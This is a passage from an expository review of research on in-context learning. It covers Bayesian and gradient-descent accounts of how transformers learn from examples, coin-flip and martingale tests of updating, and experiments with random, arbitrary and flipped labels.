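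With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, longer training eventually made the model specialise in its training functions. Above the threshold, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though specialising would have given it a lower training loss.

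Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training functions. But ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a different prior, a bell curve over all possible functions. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that a model's prior is simply its list of training tasks, but it doesn't show that the model stopped updating by Bayes' rule.

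*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two strategies, a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, in three settings: linear regression, a classification task and drawing balls from urns. For example, suppose a model has trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 50%, and now sees two red balls in ten draws from a new urn. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all the probability to the 50% urn, so it gives the next ball about a 0.5 chance of being red. The generalising predictor starts from a flat prior over all mixtures and gives a chance of 3/12, or 0.25.

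More diverse training moved the transformers towards the generalising predictor. Longer training could have the opposite effect, with models at intermediate diversity generalising at first and later memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both results as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, and each additional task adds to that complexity. As training continues, the advantage in fit builds up over more data and can outweigh the added complexity. With only three fitted parameters, their account predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without access to the networks' weights.

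It also predicts that the time before a model switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The threshold in the earlier study might therefore reflect too little training, since a model that seems to have settled on generalising may switch later. To check this, Raventós and colleagues trained smaller models four times as long, and the threshold stayed where it was. That makes undertraining a less likely explanation, though the switch could still come with even longer training.

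A language model's training text is far more varied than these sets of tasks, but it may still have little variety in a particular field. A model could have a broad prior over ways of labelling reviews and a very narrow one over legal systems.

### Wind tunnels for Bayesian updating

A language model's updating is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows the correct posterior. So Agarwal and colleagues built artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where they could calculate it exactly. In one, each sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 billion billion such mappings, far too many to memorise. After four examples, 16 outputs remain unused, and a Bayesian predictor gives each the same probability. Its uncertainty is then 4 bits, because choosing among 16 equally likely outputs takes four yes-or-no questions.

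A small transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. A similar-sized network without attention, which transformers use to look up earlier tokens, was off by 1.85 bits. Another transformer tracked the states of a new hidden Markov model in each sequence and stayed close to the right answer on sequences two and a half times as long as those it was trained on.

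In the wind tunnel, LSTMs managed the mapping task but failed on the hidden Markov models. Yet they had done better than transformers on GINC, which is also built from hidden Markov models. The likely reason is that GINC uses the same five concepts throughout, so a network can store them in its weights, while the wind tunnel supplies a new process each time. Near-perfect updating on one task therefore doesn't guarantee the same on another that looks similar.

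*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) sets a harder problem, where the network must also infer what kind of rule applies. Each sequence followed either a shift, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps round at 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first example fits both equally well. If the second shows the same shift, it favours a shift by 15 to 1, and a third that matches raises this to 210 to 1. If the two kinds of rule were equally likely at the start, a shift is then 99.5% probable.

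A small transformer learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. When Dalal and colleagues gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network 112 times as large still had an error of 1.17 bits. A transformer trained only to decode symbols reached 100% accuracy, so reading the key was not the obstacle. One that had to decode a symbol and then add to it reached 18.6%. The error fell to 0.009 bits when the unfamiliar symbols kept the same meanings throughout training. It was equally small when the meanings changed but the rule was to swap symbols in pairs, which a network can detect without arithmetic.

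This suggests that a model in an unfamiliar domain may know a chemical law and be able to read a laboratory's private codes, yet fail to apply the law to the codes. However, the networks in the experiment were small and trained on one task, and a large language model could translate the codes in writing before it calculates.

Dalal and colleagues also tried the pair-swapping task on five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' uncertainty fell as examples accumulated, but their probabilities were far from the calculated ones. GPT-4o came closest, with its probability that the rule was pair-swapping off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.004 for the small transformer. The comparison is unfair to the commercial models because their prompt specified that the mapping was one-to-one but not that half of all the mappings swapped symbols in pairs, so they lacked the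 prior used to calculate the correct answer. Dalal and colleagues could also estimate these models' probabilities only roughly, from the five most probable tokens or from 20 sampled answers.

### The gradient-descent account

A rival explanation is that a transformer learns from examples by gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train the network itself. Gradient descent measures a model's error and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that the network does this to a small temporary model while it processes the prompt, leaving its own weights unchanged.

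Suppose each output is an unknown slope times the input, and the temporary model starts with a slope of 0. One step of gradient descent sets the slope to the step size times the average of input times output across the examples. The prediction for a new input is this slope times that input, which equals a sum of the examples' outputs, each weighted in proportion to the product of its own input and the new one.

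An attention layer computes sums of much the same form. It compares the current token with the earlier ones and adds up information from each according to how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems, and it learned the same solution. They expect this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and say other mechanisms may produce it too.

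The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can agree completely. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, ridge regression gives the mean of the Bayesian posterior when both the prior and the noise follow bell curves. For a single slope, with a prior centred on 0 and a variance of 1, the formula is:

estimated slope = sum of (input × output) / (sum of squared inputs + noise variance)

If five examples have input 1, an average output of 2 and a noise variance of 5, the Bayesian estimate is 10/(5 + 5), or 1. This is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the examples' average of 2, so the prior gets a weight of 0.5. Gradient descent also starts at 0, and if it runs for long enough it ends at 2, where the prior has no effect. But one step with a step size of 0.5 gives 1, so stopping early has the same effect as the prior. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training tunes the step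 size to give the lowest average error across tasks, so training can build a suitable prior into the procedure.

With several unknown coefficients, one step is usually not enough, but larger networks can do more. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can perform ridge regression accurately enough to get close to the lowest possible error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports experiments in which trained transformers matched gradient descent, ridge regression or ordinary least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. Transformers that were both wide and deep converged on the Bayesian answer.

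Evidence for gradient descent inside a network need not be evidence against Bayesian inference, because gradient descent is a way of computing an answer and Bayes' rule specifies what the answer should be. The two give different answers when the prior has several peaks. With Lin and Lee's two groups of slopes, the Bayesian answer depends on the probability of each group, but a single ridge regression doesn't account for groups.

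### From small networks to natural prompts

These results don't prove that a large language model updates correctly on five examples from a real domain. The theorem of Xie and colleagues assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, that hidden Markov models generated the training text, and that the right concept is among those used to generate it. It also describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on natural text contain anything like the mechanisms they found in small ones.

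The general argument from training loss is weakest for unusual prompts. If text about invented legal systems makes up a tiny part of the training data, a model can handle it badly with almost no effect on its average loss. Small-scale experiments on GINC show that networks can predict ordinary documents about equally well but differ in how well they use examples. On one version of the dataset, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, but got 81% and 85% of few-shot answers right. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss, 1.35, got 96% right.

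The theorem about next-token prediction also does not cover a model whose later training rewards something else, such as responses that people prefer.

A more basic problem is that nobody can list the tasks in a large body of text or say how common each one is. Raventós and colleagues note that this makes it hard to apply their results to language. Without this information, researchers can't calculate the posterior that a language model should reach. They could try to infer a prior from the model's answers, but with enough freedom in choosing the prior, they could make many answers look Bayesian. Tests are more informative when they check for properties that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior. The martingale test, for example, checks whether a model's predictions drift in a predictable direction.

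## Do language models update by the right amount?

A model can follow Bayes' rule and still update its predictions too much or too little. In the film example, after five contradictions, the reasoner was almost certain that the labels were flipped if it assumed they were 90% reliable, but still favoured the usual meaning if it assumed they were 60% reliable. Both conclusions are consistent with Bayes' rule, because each follows from some prior and some strength of evidence. But if the labels really are 90% reliable, the reasoner that assumed 60% updated much too little.

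Researchers need data for which they can calculate the right prediction to judge whether a model updates by the right amount. Coin flips are the simplest case. With a flat prior over the coin's chance of heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), counting the flips seen so far.

### Poor priors and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model gave "heads" a higher probability than "tails" when the prompt included no earlier flips.

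Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change the models' predictions. Models without instruction tuning kept the probability of heads at roughly 60% to 80% whatever figure the prompt gave. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Example flips worked better than statements. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, though even 100 did not close the gap. If the statement is reliable, it should affect predictions more than three flips do, because it gives the bias directly, while three tails in a row favour a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time over a fair one by only about 4 to 1.

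Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating. The large improvement after three flips supports this, but the error that remains after 100 flips does not, because a prior worth ten imaginary flips would by then have a weight of only 10/110, or about 0.09.

Another of their experiments suggests that models also go wrong by discounting earlier evidence. They showed each model 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary updating, which counts every flip equally, did not match the models' predictions. A version that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a fixed discount factor at each new flip matched them much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The last column below converts each factor into the number of fully weighted flips that the model's estimate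 rests on in the long run.

| Model | Fitted discount factor | Evidence retained, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The discount on earlier examples is severe for most of these models, though Gupta and colleagues call it slight. If a prompt shows four heads and then a tail, counting every flip equally from a flat prior gives a 71% chance of heads next, while applying the discount factor fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives 45%. If the tail comes first, equal counting still gives 71%, but the discounted version gives 96%.

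Some discounting of earlier flips was reasonable in this experiment because the coin changed halfway through, so the fitted factors may overstate how much the models discount when a coin stays the same. But a memory of two flips is far too short for a coin that changes once in a hundred flips. Discounting this heavy would also explain why the estimate still had an error after 100 flips from an unchanging coin, since it would depend on only the last few flips.

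In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest model mostly did worse than the smaller ones at using the flips.

### Too little movement and too much

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference between small and large models. The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. The prompt said that the coin had an unknown bias, then gave 100 flips, one per message, from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. Each request for a prediction included the running totals, so the models didn't have to count. The models answered A or B, and the researchers swapped the meanings of the letters and averaged the results to cancel any preference for one letter.

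Predictions for the three coins moved further apart as the models saw more flips, and more clearly so in larger models. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100% when the right answer was far from both.

Samanta and colleagues treat these probabilities as beliefs, which would make the larger models overconfident. But a model that puts 98% on "heads" may have estimated the coin's bias correctly and then picked the likelier side. Heads is the best guess on every flip of a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, and developers train instruction-tuned models to give good answers, not to reproduce frequencies. The 98% would still mislead anyone who uses it as a measure of confidence, but the fault would lie in how the model turns a belief into an answer.

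The models' accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided into messages. Qwen 3B's predictions were off by an average of 26 percentage points when each flip had its own message, 15 when ten flips shared a message, and 18 when one message held all 100. A Bayesian would have made the same predictions each time because the evidence was the same. The gap between formats was smaller in larger models.

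In another BayesBench task, models saw up to 50 film ratings from one user and had to infer which of four viewer types the user was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type but not reliably better at predicting the rating. A model can therefore update well on which hypothesis is true and still use that hypothesis poorly when making predictions.

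### The martingale test

The coin studies compare models with a reasoner who has a flat prior, so a model with a different but defensible prior would look wrong. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that any Bayesian should pass, whatever the prior, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

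The test relies on the martingale property: a reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of its later predictions, weighted by how probable it considers each possible future. Suppose a reasoner with a flat prior has seen three heads and a tail, so it gives heads a chance of 4/6. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is

4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6

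which is the prediction it started with. To see why this must hold, compare the fifth flip with the fiftieth. If order carries no information, the two have the same chance of heads given the first four flips. But the chance of heads on the fiftieth is also the average of the predictions that the reasoner would make after seeing the 45 flips in between. So that average has to equal the prediction for the fifth. A reasoner who expects future evidence to push its belief upwards on average should have moved it already.

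Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why this matters in practice. A company has enrolled 100 patients to compare a new headache drug with ibuprofen, and it has results for 50. To decide whether to continue, it has a language model invent the other 50 patients one at a time, and repeats this many times. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a 60% chance of recovery but, after inventing 49 patients, gives patient 100 a 70% chance on average across the repeats. Nobody has collected any new data, so nothing justifies the ten-point increase. The company's decision could then depend on which patient the model happened to invent first. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

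The study tested models that are now several generations old: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiment, each model saw 50 outcomes and then generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 further outcomes, although GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent over 100 outcomes. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task with sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In the coin experiment, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

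Failures over long runs are weaker evidence of bad updating than failures over short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of losing the pattern at each step, it has a 22% chance of losing it within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A drift over a long run may therefore mean that the model has stopped treating the text as coin flips, rather than that it updates badly on them. Falck and colleagues give this as a reason to concentrate on short runs.

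An updating procedure can pass the test and still update by the wrong amount. The discounted updating that Gupta and colleagues fitted to their models passes exactly. Each flip moves the prediction too far, but the possible moves up and down still balance. The prediction after the same five flips was either 45% or 96%, depending on their order.

Another check by Falck and colleagues is better at catching such a procedure. They measured whether a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks at the right rate as it sees more examples, which cannot happen if the model forgets old flips. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the right rate.

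### Newer tests and a reply

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, each with its earlier answers in context, and read the probability of each option directly. A model's own answers add no information about the question, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. In an example from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently.

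But a model can settle on a belief that is inaccurate or held with the wrong confidence. Without those starting answers, Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 50% over the repeated runs, compared with 78% when it answered each question directly. With one starting answer, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.15. With five, its predictions drifted less and its accuracy rose, but the gap widened to 0.20. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and Kim and colleagues accept that coherence does not guarantee calibration. Their test also holds the evidence fixed, so it cannot measure whether a model updates enough when it sees new examples.

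Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the martingale critique's point that a model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable examples is not an exact Bayesian. They ask how much worse its predictions are as a result. They define the model's loss as how much less probability it gives to the next outcome than a Bayesian would, expressed in bits. Averaging the model's predictions over many orders of the same examples gives an expected loss no greater than that of a single order picked at random, and the difference is the part of the loss due to order sensitivity.

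After 256 outcomes of a coin-like process, the total loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. That amounts to giving the next outcome a probability about 1% lower than a Bayesian would, which hardly matters for most purposes. These figures come from predictions mixed with 1% of an even guess to prevent extreme errors.

In another test, Chlon and colleagues found larger losses with fewer examples. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of numbers linked by a noisy linear relation and had it predict the next digit. After 100 pairs, the loss was 0.13 bits, equivalent to a probability about 9% too low. After 25 pairs, it was 0.39 bits, or about 24% too low. Small losses on long prompts are therefore a poor guide to the loss after five examples.

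The same work gives some evidence that the models use a prior. After a single "2", a predictor that copies the observed frequencies would be certain that the next symbol is also "2". The Qwen models assigned up to 68% of their probability to symbols that had not yet appeared. Overall, their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, and the difference was largest with few examples.

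### How fast examples add up

Coins test updating where a model has no strong expectations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied what happens when every example goes against the model's usual behaviour. They describe the result with an equation:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the behaviour that the examples show. N is the number of examples, all of which agree. The first term, b, is the log prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose their force. The model changes its behaviour when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

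N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −3, so the prior odds are about 20 to 1 against the new behaviour, and γ is 1. If α is 0, each example adds 1 to the log odds, and three examples bring them to zero. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and reaching zero takes nine examples.

For independent examples, α should be 0, because their log likelihood ratios add up and the ninth example counts as much as the first. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the first example multiplies the odds by 2.7, the ninth by 1.2 and the hundredth by 1.05.

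Later examples can deserve less weight, for instance when examples share a source or their reliability is in doubt. If labels are equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable, the first contradiction multiplies the odds of a flip by 3. The second multiplies them by 2.3, and each later one by a little over 2. The multiplier levels off here, whereas with a positive α it keeps falling towards 1.

Bigelow and colleagues included α because earlier researchers had found that a model's error on each successive example shrinks as a power of the number of examples. They did not derive α from Bayes' rule, so their equation is Bayesian in form but includes an observed departure from Bayesian updating.

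The researchers tested the equation on sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, using up to 128 examples per prompt. The equation's predictions for conditions left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour. That figure covers runs in which the researchers also altered the model's internal activations, which the full equation handles with an extra term. The fit was about as good when the examples showed answers typical of a particular personality, though the models needed far fewer examples to adopt these personalities than to adopt the swapped labels.

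The equation can fit a model closely even if the model updates by the wrong amount. The researchers chose the equation's constants to match each model and dataset, so it would still fit a model that started from an unreasonable prior or gave the evidence too little weight. They also fitted the equation to averages over 100 prompts for each number of examples. Such an average rises smoothly even if the model switches abruptly in each prompt, as long as the switch comes after different numbers of examples in different prompts.

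The equation helps separate two explanations of a slow change. A model that switches after nine examples may have a moderate prior and discount later examples, or have a very strong prior and count every example in full. The table gives the probability of the new behaviour in each case, with γ set to 1.

| Examples | Moderate prior, full evidence (b = −3, α = 0) | Moderate prior, fading evidence (b = −3, α = 0.5) | Strong prior, full evidence (b = −9, α = 0) |
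|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 32% | 2% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 73% | 99.9% |

The last two columns agree only at nine examples. From five examples to 16, the model with fading evidence stays undecided, while the model with the strong prior goes from near-certainty one way to near-certainty the other. Someone who tests a model with only one number of examples can't tell which fault it has. The remedies differ because more examples will soon overcome a strong prior, but they have less and less effect when each one counts for less than the last.

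### Falling back on common words

The priors so far concern coins and labels. A language model also has a more basic prior, which is how often each token occurs in text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's output layer, the part that turns its internal state into probabilities for tokens, encodes these frequencies. By measuring how far the state points in that direction, they could write each prediction as

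probability of a token ∝ frequency^λ × support from the context

Here λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. If "the" is 10,000 times as common as "Louvre", frequency favours it by 10,000 to 1 when λ is 1, by 100 to 1 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0. A negative λ favours rare tokens. Because λ can be negative, it is not a prior weight, which must lie between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues tracked λ through 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high, fell rapidly and then levelled off. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high throughout, so the fall depends on how informative the context is and not on its length. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped where the subject changed and then fell again as the new article continued. The jump is sensible, since a page about one subject is weak evidence about the wording of another. It also suggests that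 a model may fall back on common words when a prompt suddenly moves into a new domain.

Larger models tended to settle at a lower λ, and in Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero. In exact Bayesian updating, the prior keeps its full strength, equivalent to a λ of 1, even when the evidence outweighs it. But a lower λ alone doesn't show that these models update too much, because Liu and colleagues separate the prior from the context by their geometry inside the network, and the part they attribute to context may not be a true likelihood.

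A more direct test is to change λ and see whether the answers improve. On 1,536 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally scored 87.7%. Scaling λ to 65% of its usual value removed about one error in seven, while increasing it made the results worse. In one problem about sharing biscuits at a party, the unaltered model left out the host because commas are so common that it ranked one just above the word "invited". With λ reduced, the model ranked "invited" first and reached the right answer.

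This suggests that the model gave common words too much weight, at least on these problems. The evidence for other models is weaker. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. The best of many settings will usually look better than no change by chance alone.

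## What happens when the labels in the examples are random, meaningless or flipped?

Researchers can find out how much a model relies on the labels in its examples by changing only those labels. The table shows one sentiment prompt with four different sets of labels, one per column. The model sees the first four reviews with the labels from one column and then has to label the fifth. The last row gives the answer that fits the examples.

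| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Arbitrary labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat. | negative | negative | foo | positive |
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | positive | negative | bar | negative |
| Two hours that I will never get back. | negative | positive | foo | positive |
| The best thing I have seen all year. | positive | positive | bar | negative |
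| *I would happily watch it again tomorrow.* | *positive* | *no pattern* | *bar* | *negative* |

When the labels are correct, the prior and the examples favour the same answer, so the result reveals little about which one the model used. Random labels carry no information about the reviews, so a model that still answers correctly must have recognised the task and used its prior for the rest. With arbitrary labels, such as "bar" for praise, nothing in training links the label to its meaning, so the model has to get the pairing from the examples. With flipped labels, the prior and the examples favour different answers, so the model's answer indicates which had more influence.

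Scoring also differs between random-label and flipped-label studies. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that researchers who randomise labels still want the model to give the true label, while those who flip labels want it to infer the new relationship. Some flipped-label studies still report accuracy against the true labels, and in those studies a low score means that the model followed the examples.

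### Random labels barely change accuracy

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of random labels, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

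They then made every label wrong, testing two models, GPT-J and MetaICL, on both kinds of task. In three of the four combinations, examples with wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples gave over zero-shot answering. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

If the pairing of inputs and labels mattered so little, the examples must have helped in another way. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences from another source, most models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. So the examples helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available.

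The set of label words strongly influences a model's predictions. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and labelled them at random with five nonsense words: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. When the next description fitted a dog, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this conflicts with the Bayesian account, since random nonsense matches no coherent concept and so shouldn't keep the model from answering "dog". That argument is weak, because a reasoner who has seen eight nonsense labels in a row has excellent evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, even if it can't tell which word to expect.

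More worryingly, when all eight labels in the prompt were "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights labelled at most 12% of dogs correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and none when all eight were. Prompts like this can arise by accident, since five examples drawn at random from two equally common classes will all share a label one time in 16.

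### Recognising the task and learning the pairing

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used random and arbitrary labels to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families on 16 classification datasets. The arbitrary labels were numbers, letters or symbols, used in prompts without any wording that revealed the task. They also reassigned the numbers to the classes for every prompt, because models tend to associate "0" with "negative".

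With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, already scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did about as well with numbers for labels as with the correct words.

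When the model was small or the examples were few, unfamiliar labels paired consistently with the inputs mostly produced lower accuracy than familiar labels paired at random. Five examples is few enough for this to apply, at least for models of that generation.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

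The term "task learning" overstates what tests with arbitrary labels measure. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which sentiment. Pan and colleagues accept that mapping new labels back to known concepts could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, kept the labels "foo" and "bar" but replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt, so that the sentences gradually lost their meaning. Small models dropped to chance once a quarter to a half of the words had changed. When every word had changed, even the largest models, including Google's PaLM-540B, did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. The models' success with arbitrary labels therefore depended on understanding the inputs.

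Models did learn somewhat from examples that had no familiar meaning. In another test by Wei and colleagues, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 points after 32 examples, but a standard statistical classifier did better than any of the language models.

### What accuracy hides

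A model can change its beliefs a great deal without changing its accuracy. Suppose a reasoner considers two hypotheses about a prompt: the labels have their usual meaning and are 90% reliable, or they have nothing to do with the reviews. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 for the usual meaning, so it gives "positive" a probability of 88% for a glowing review. It then sees 16 examples, eight labelled correctly and eight wrongly, as is typical of random labelling. These favour the second hypothesis by about 3,500 to 1. The probability of "positive" falls to 50.2%, but it is still the more likely label.

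This reasoner has learned from the labels that they are noise. It still considers "positive" the most likely label for the next glowing review, but only slightly, so its accuracy is unchanged. Anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that it had ignored the labels.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore repeated the random-label experiment and measured probabilities. They tested LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the context window. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer. For Llama-2-70B, this happened on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the model's probability for the correct label was typically about 40%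 lower with random labels than with correct ones. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the difference was only about 4%.

Whether random labels seem to hurt a model can depend on the measure used. On SST-2, they reduced the probabilities for all the Falcon models, but only Falcon-40B lost much accuracy.

Kossen and colleagues offer further reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Random labels do more damage as the number of examples grows, and Min and colleagues mostly used no more than 16. Larger models are also affected more, and GPT-3 was the only model in that study with more than 20 billion weights. On some datasets the models may have been close to guessing already, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues note that several of their models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets.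 Pan and colleagues also found that the gap between correct and random labels widened with model size and the number of examples.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Examples can help largely by identifying the task, as Min and colleagues found, while their labels still change the model's predictions. The later evidence rules out only the stronger claim that models ignore how inputs are paired with labels.

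Kossen and colleagues tested that claim with a task that could not have been in any model's training data. They took 109 private Slack messages that two of them had exchanged, 58 by one and 51 by the other, and asked models to identify the author of each. A model might have learned in training that people differ in punctuation and tone, but it could not have learned how these two people write, so any model that did better than guessing must have learned something from the labels. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did, and the Llama-2 models improved with size.

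### Following flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to use the label words contrary to their usual meaning. Wei and colleagues tested this on six of their seven tasks, leaving out the one with six classes. The tasks included film sentiment, financial sentiment and hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, or 32 in all, under the headings "Input" and "Output", with no instruction. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have an accuracy near zero.

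The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it followed the examples on roughly three-quarters of the inputs. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The small models hardly changed their answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50%. The largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about 50%, as if the examples had cancelled its prior without replacing it.

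Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, but size can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-3 model whose accuracy stopped at chance has 175 billion weights, far more than the middle-sized PaLM's 62 billion. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also had instruction tuning and other changes. Wei and colleagues class the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, so the link between size and behaviour is partly a matter of definition.

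The most informative comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which differ only in instruction tuning. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even when every label was flipped. Yet instruction tuning made the models better on average at learning arbitrary labels, with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest. The tuning therefore made the models less likely to use input-label pairings that contradicted the meaning of the label words, without weakening their ability to learn them.

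A plausible reason is that the tuning data used ordinary words as labels, always with their usual meanings. A learner that has seen thousands of such tasks has good reason to believe firmly that labels in prompts keep those meanings, much as the person in Goodman's example comes to expect each bag to hold marbles of one colour. Symbol tuning changes that experience by training models on arbitrary labels.

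Some priors were also weaker than others. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, models of every size moved towards the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues don't know why. Models may associate "subjective" and "objective" with such sentences less strongly than they associate "positive" with a rave review.

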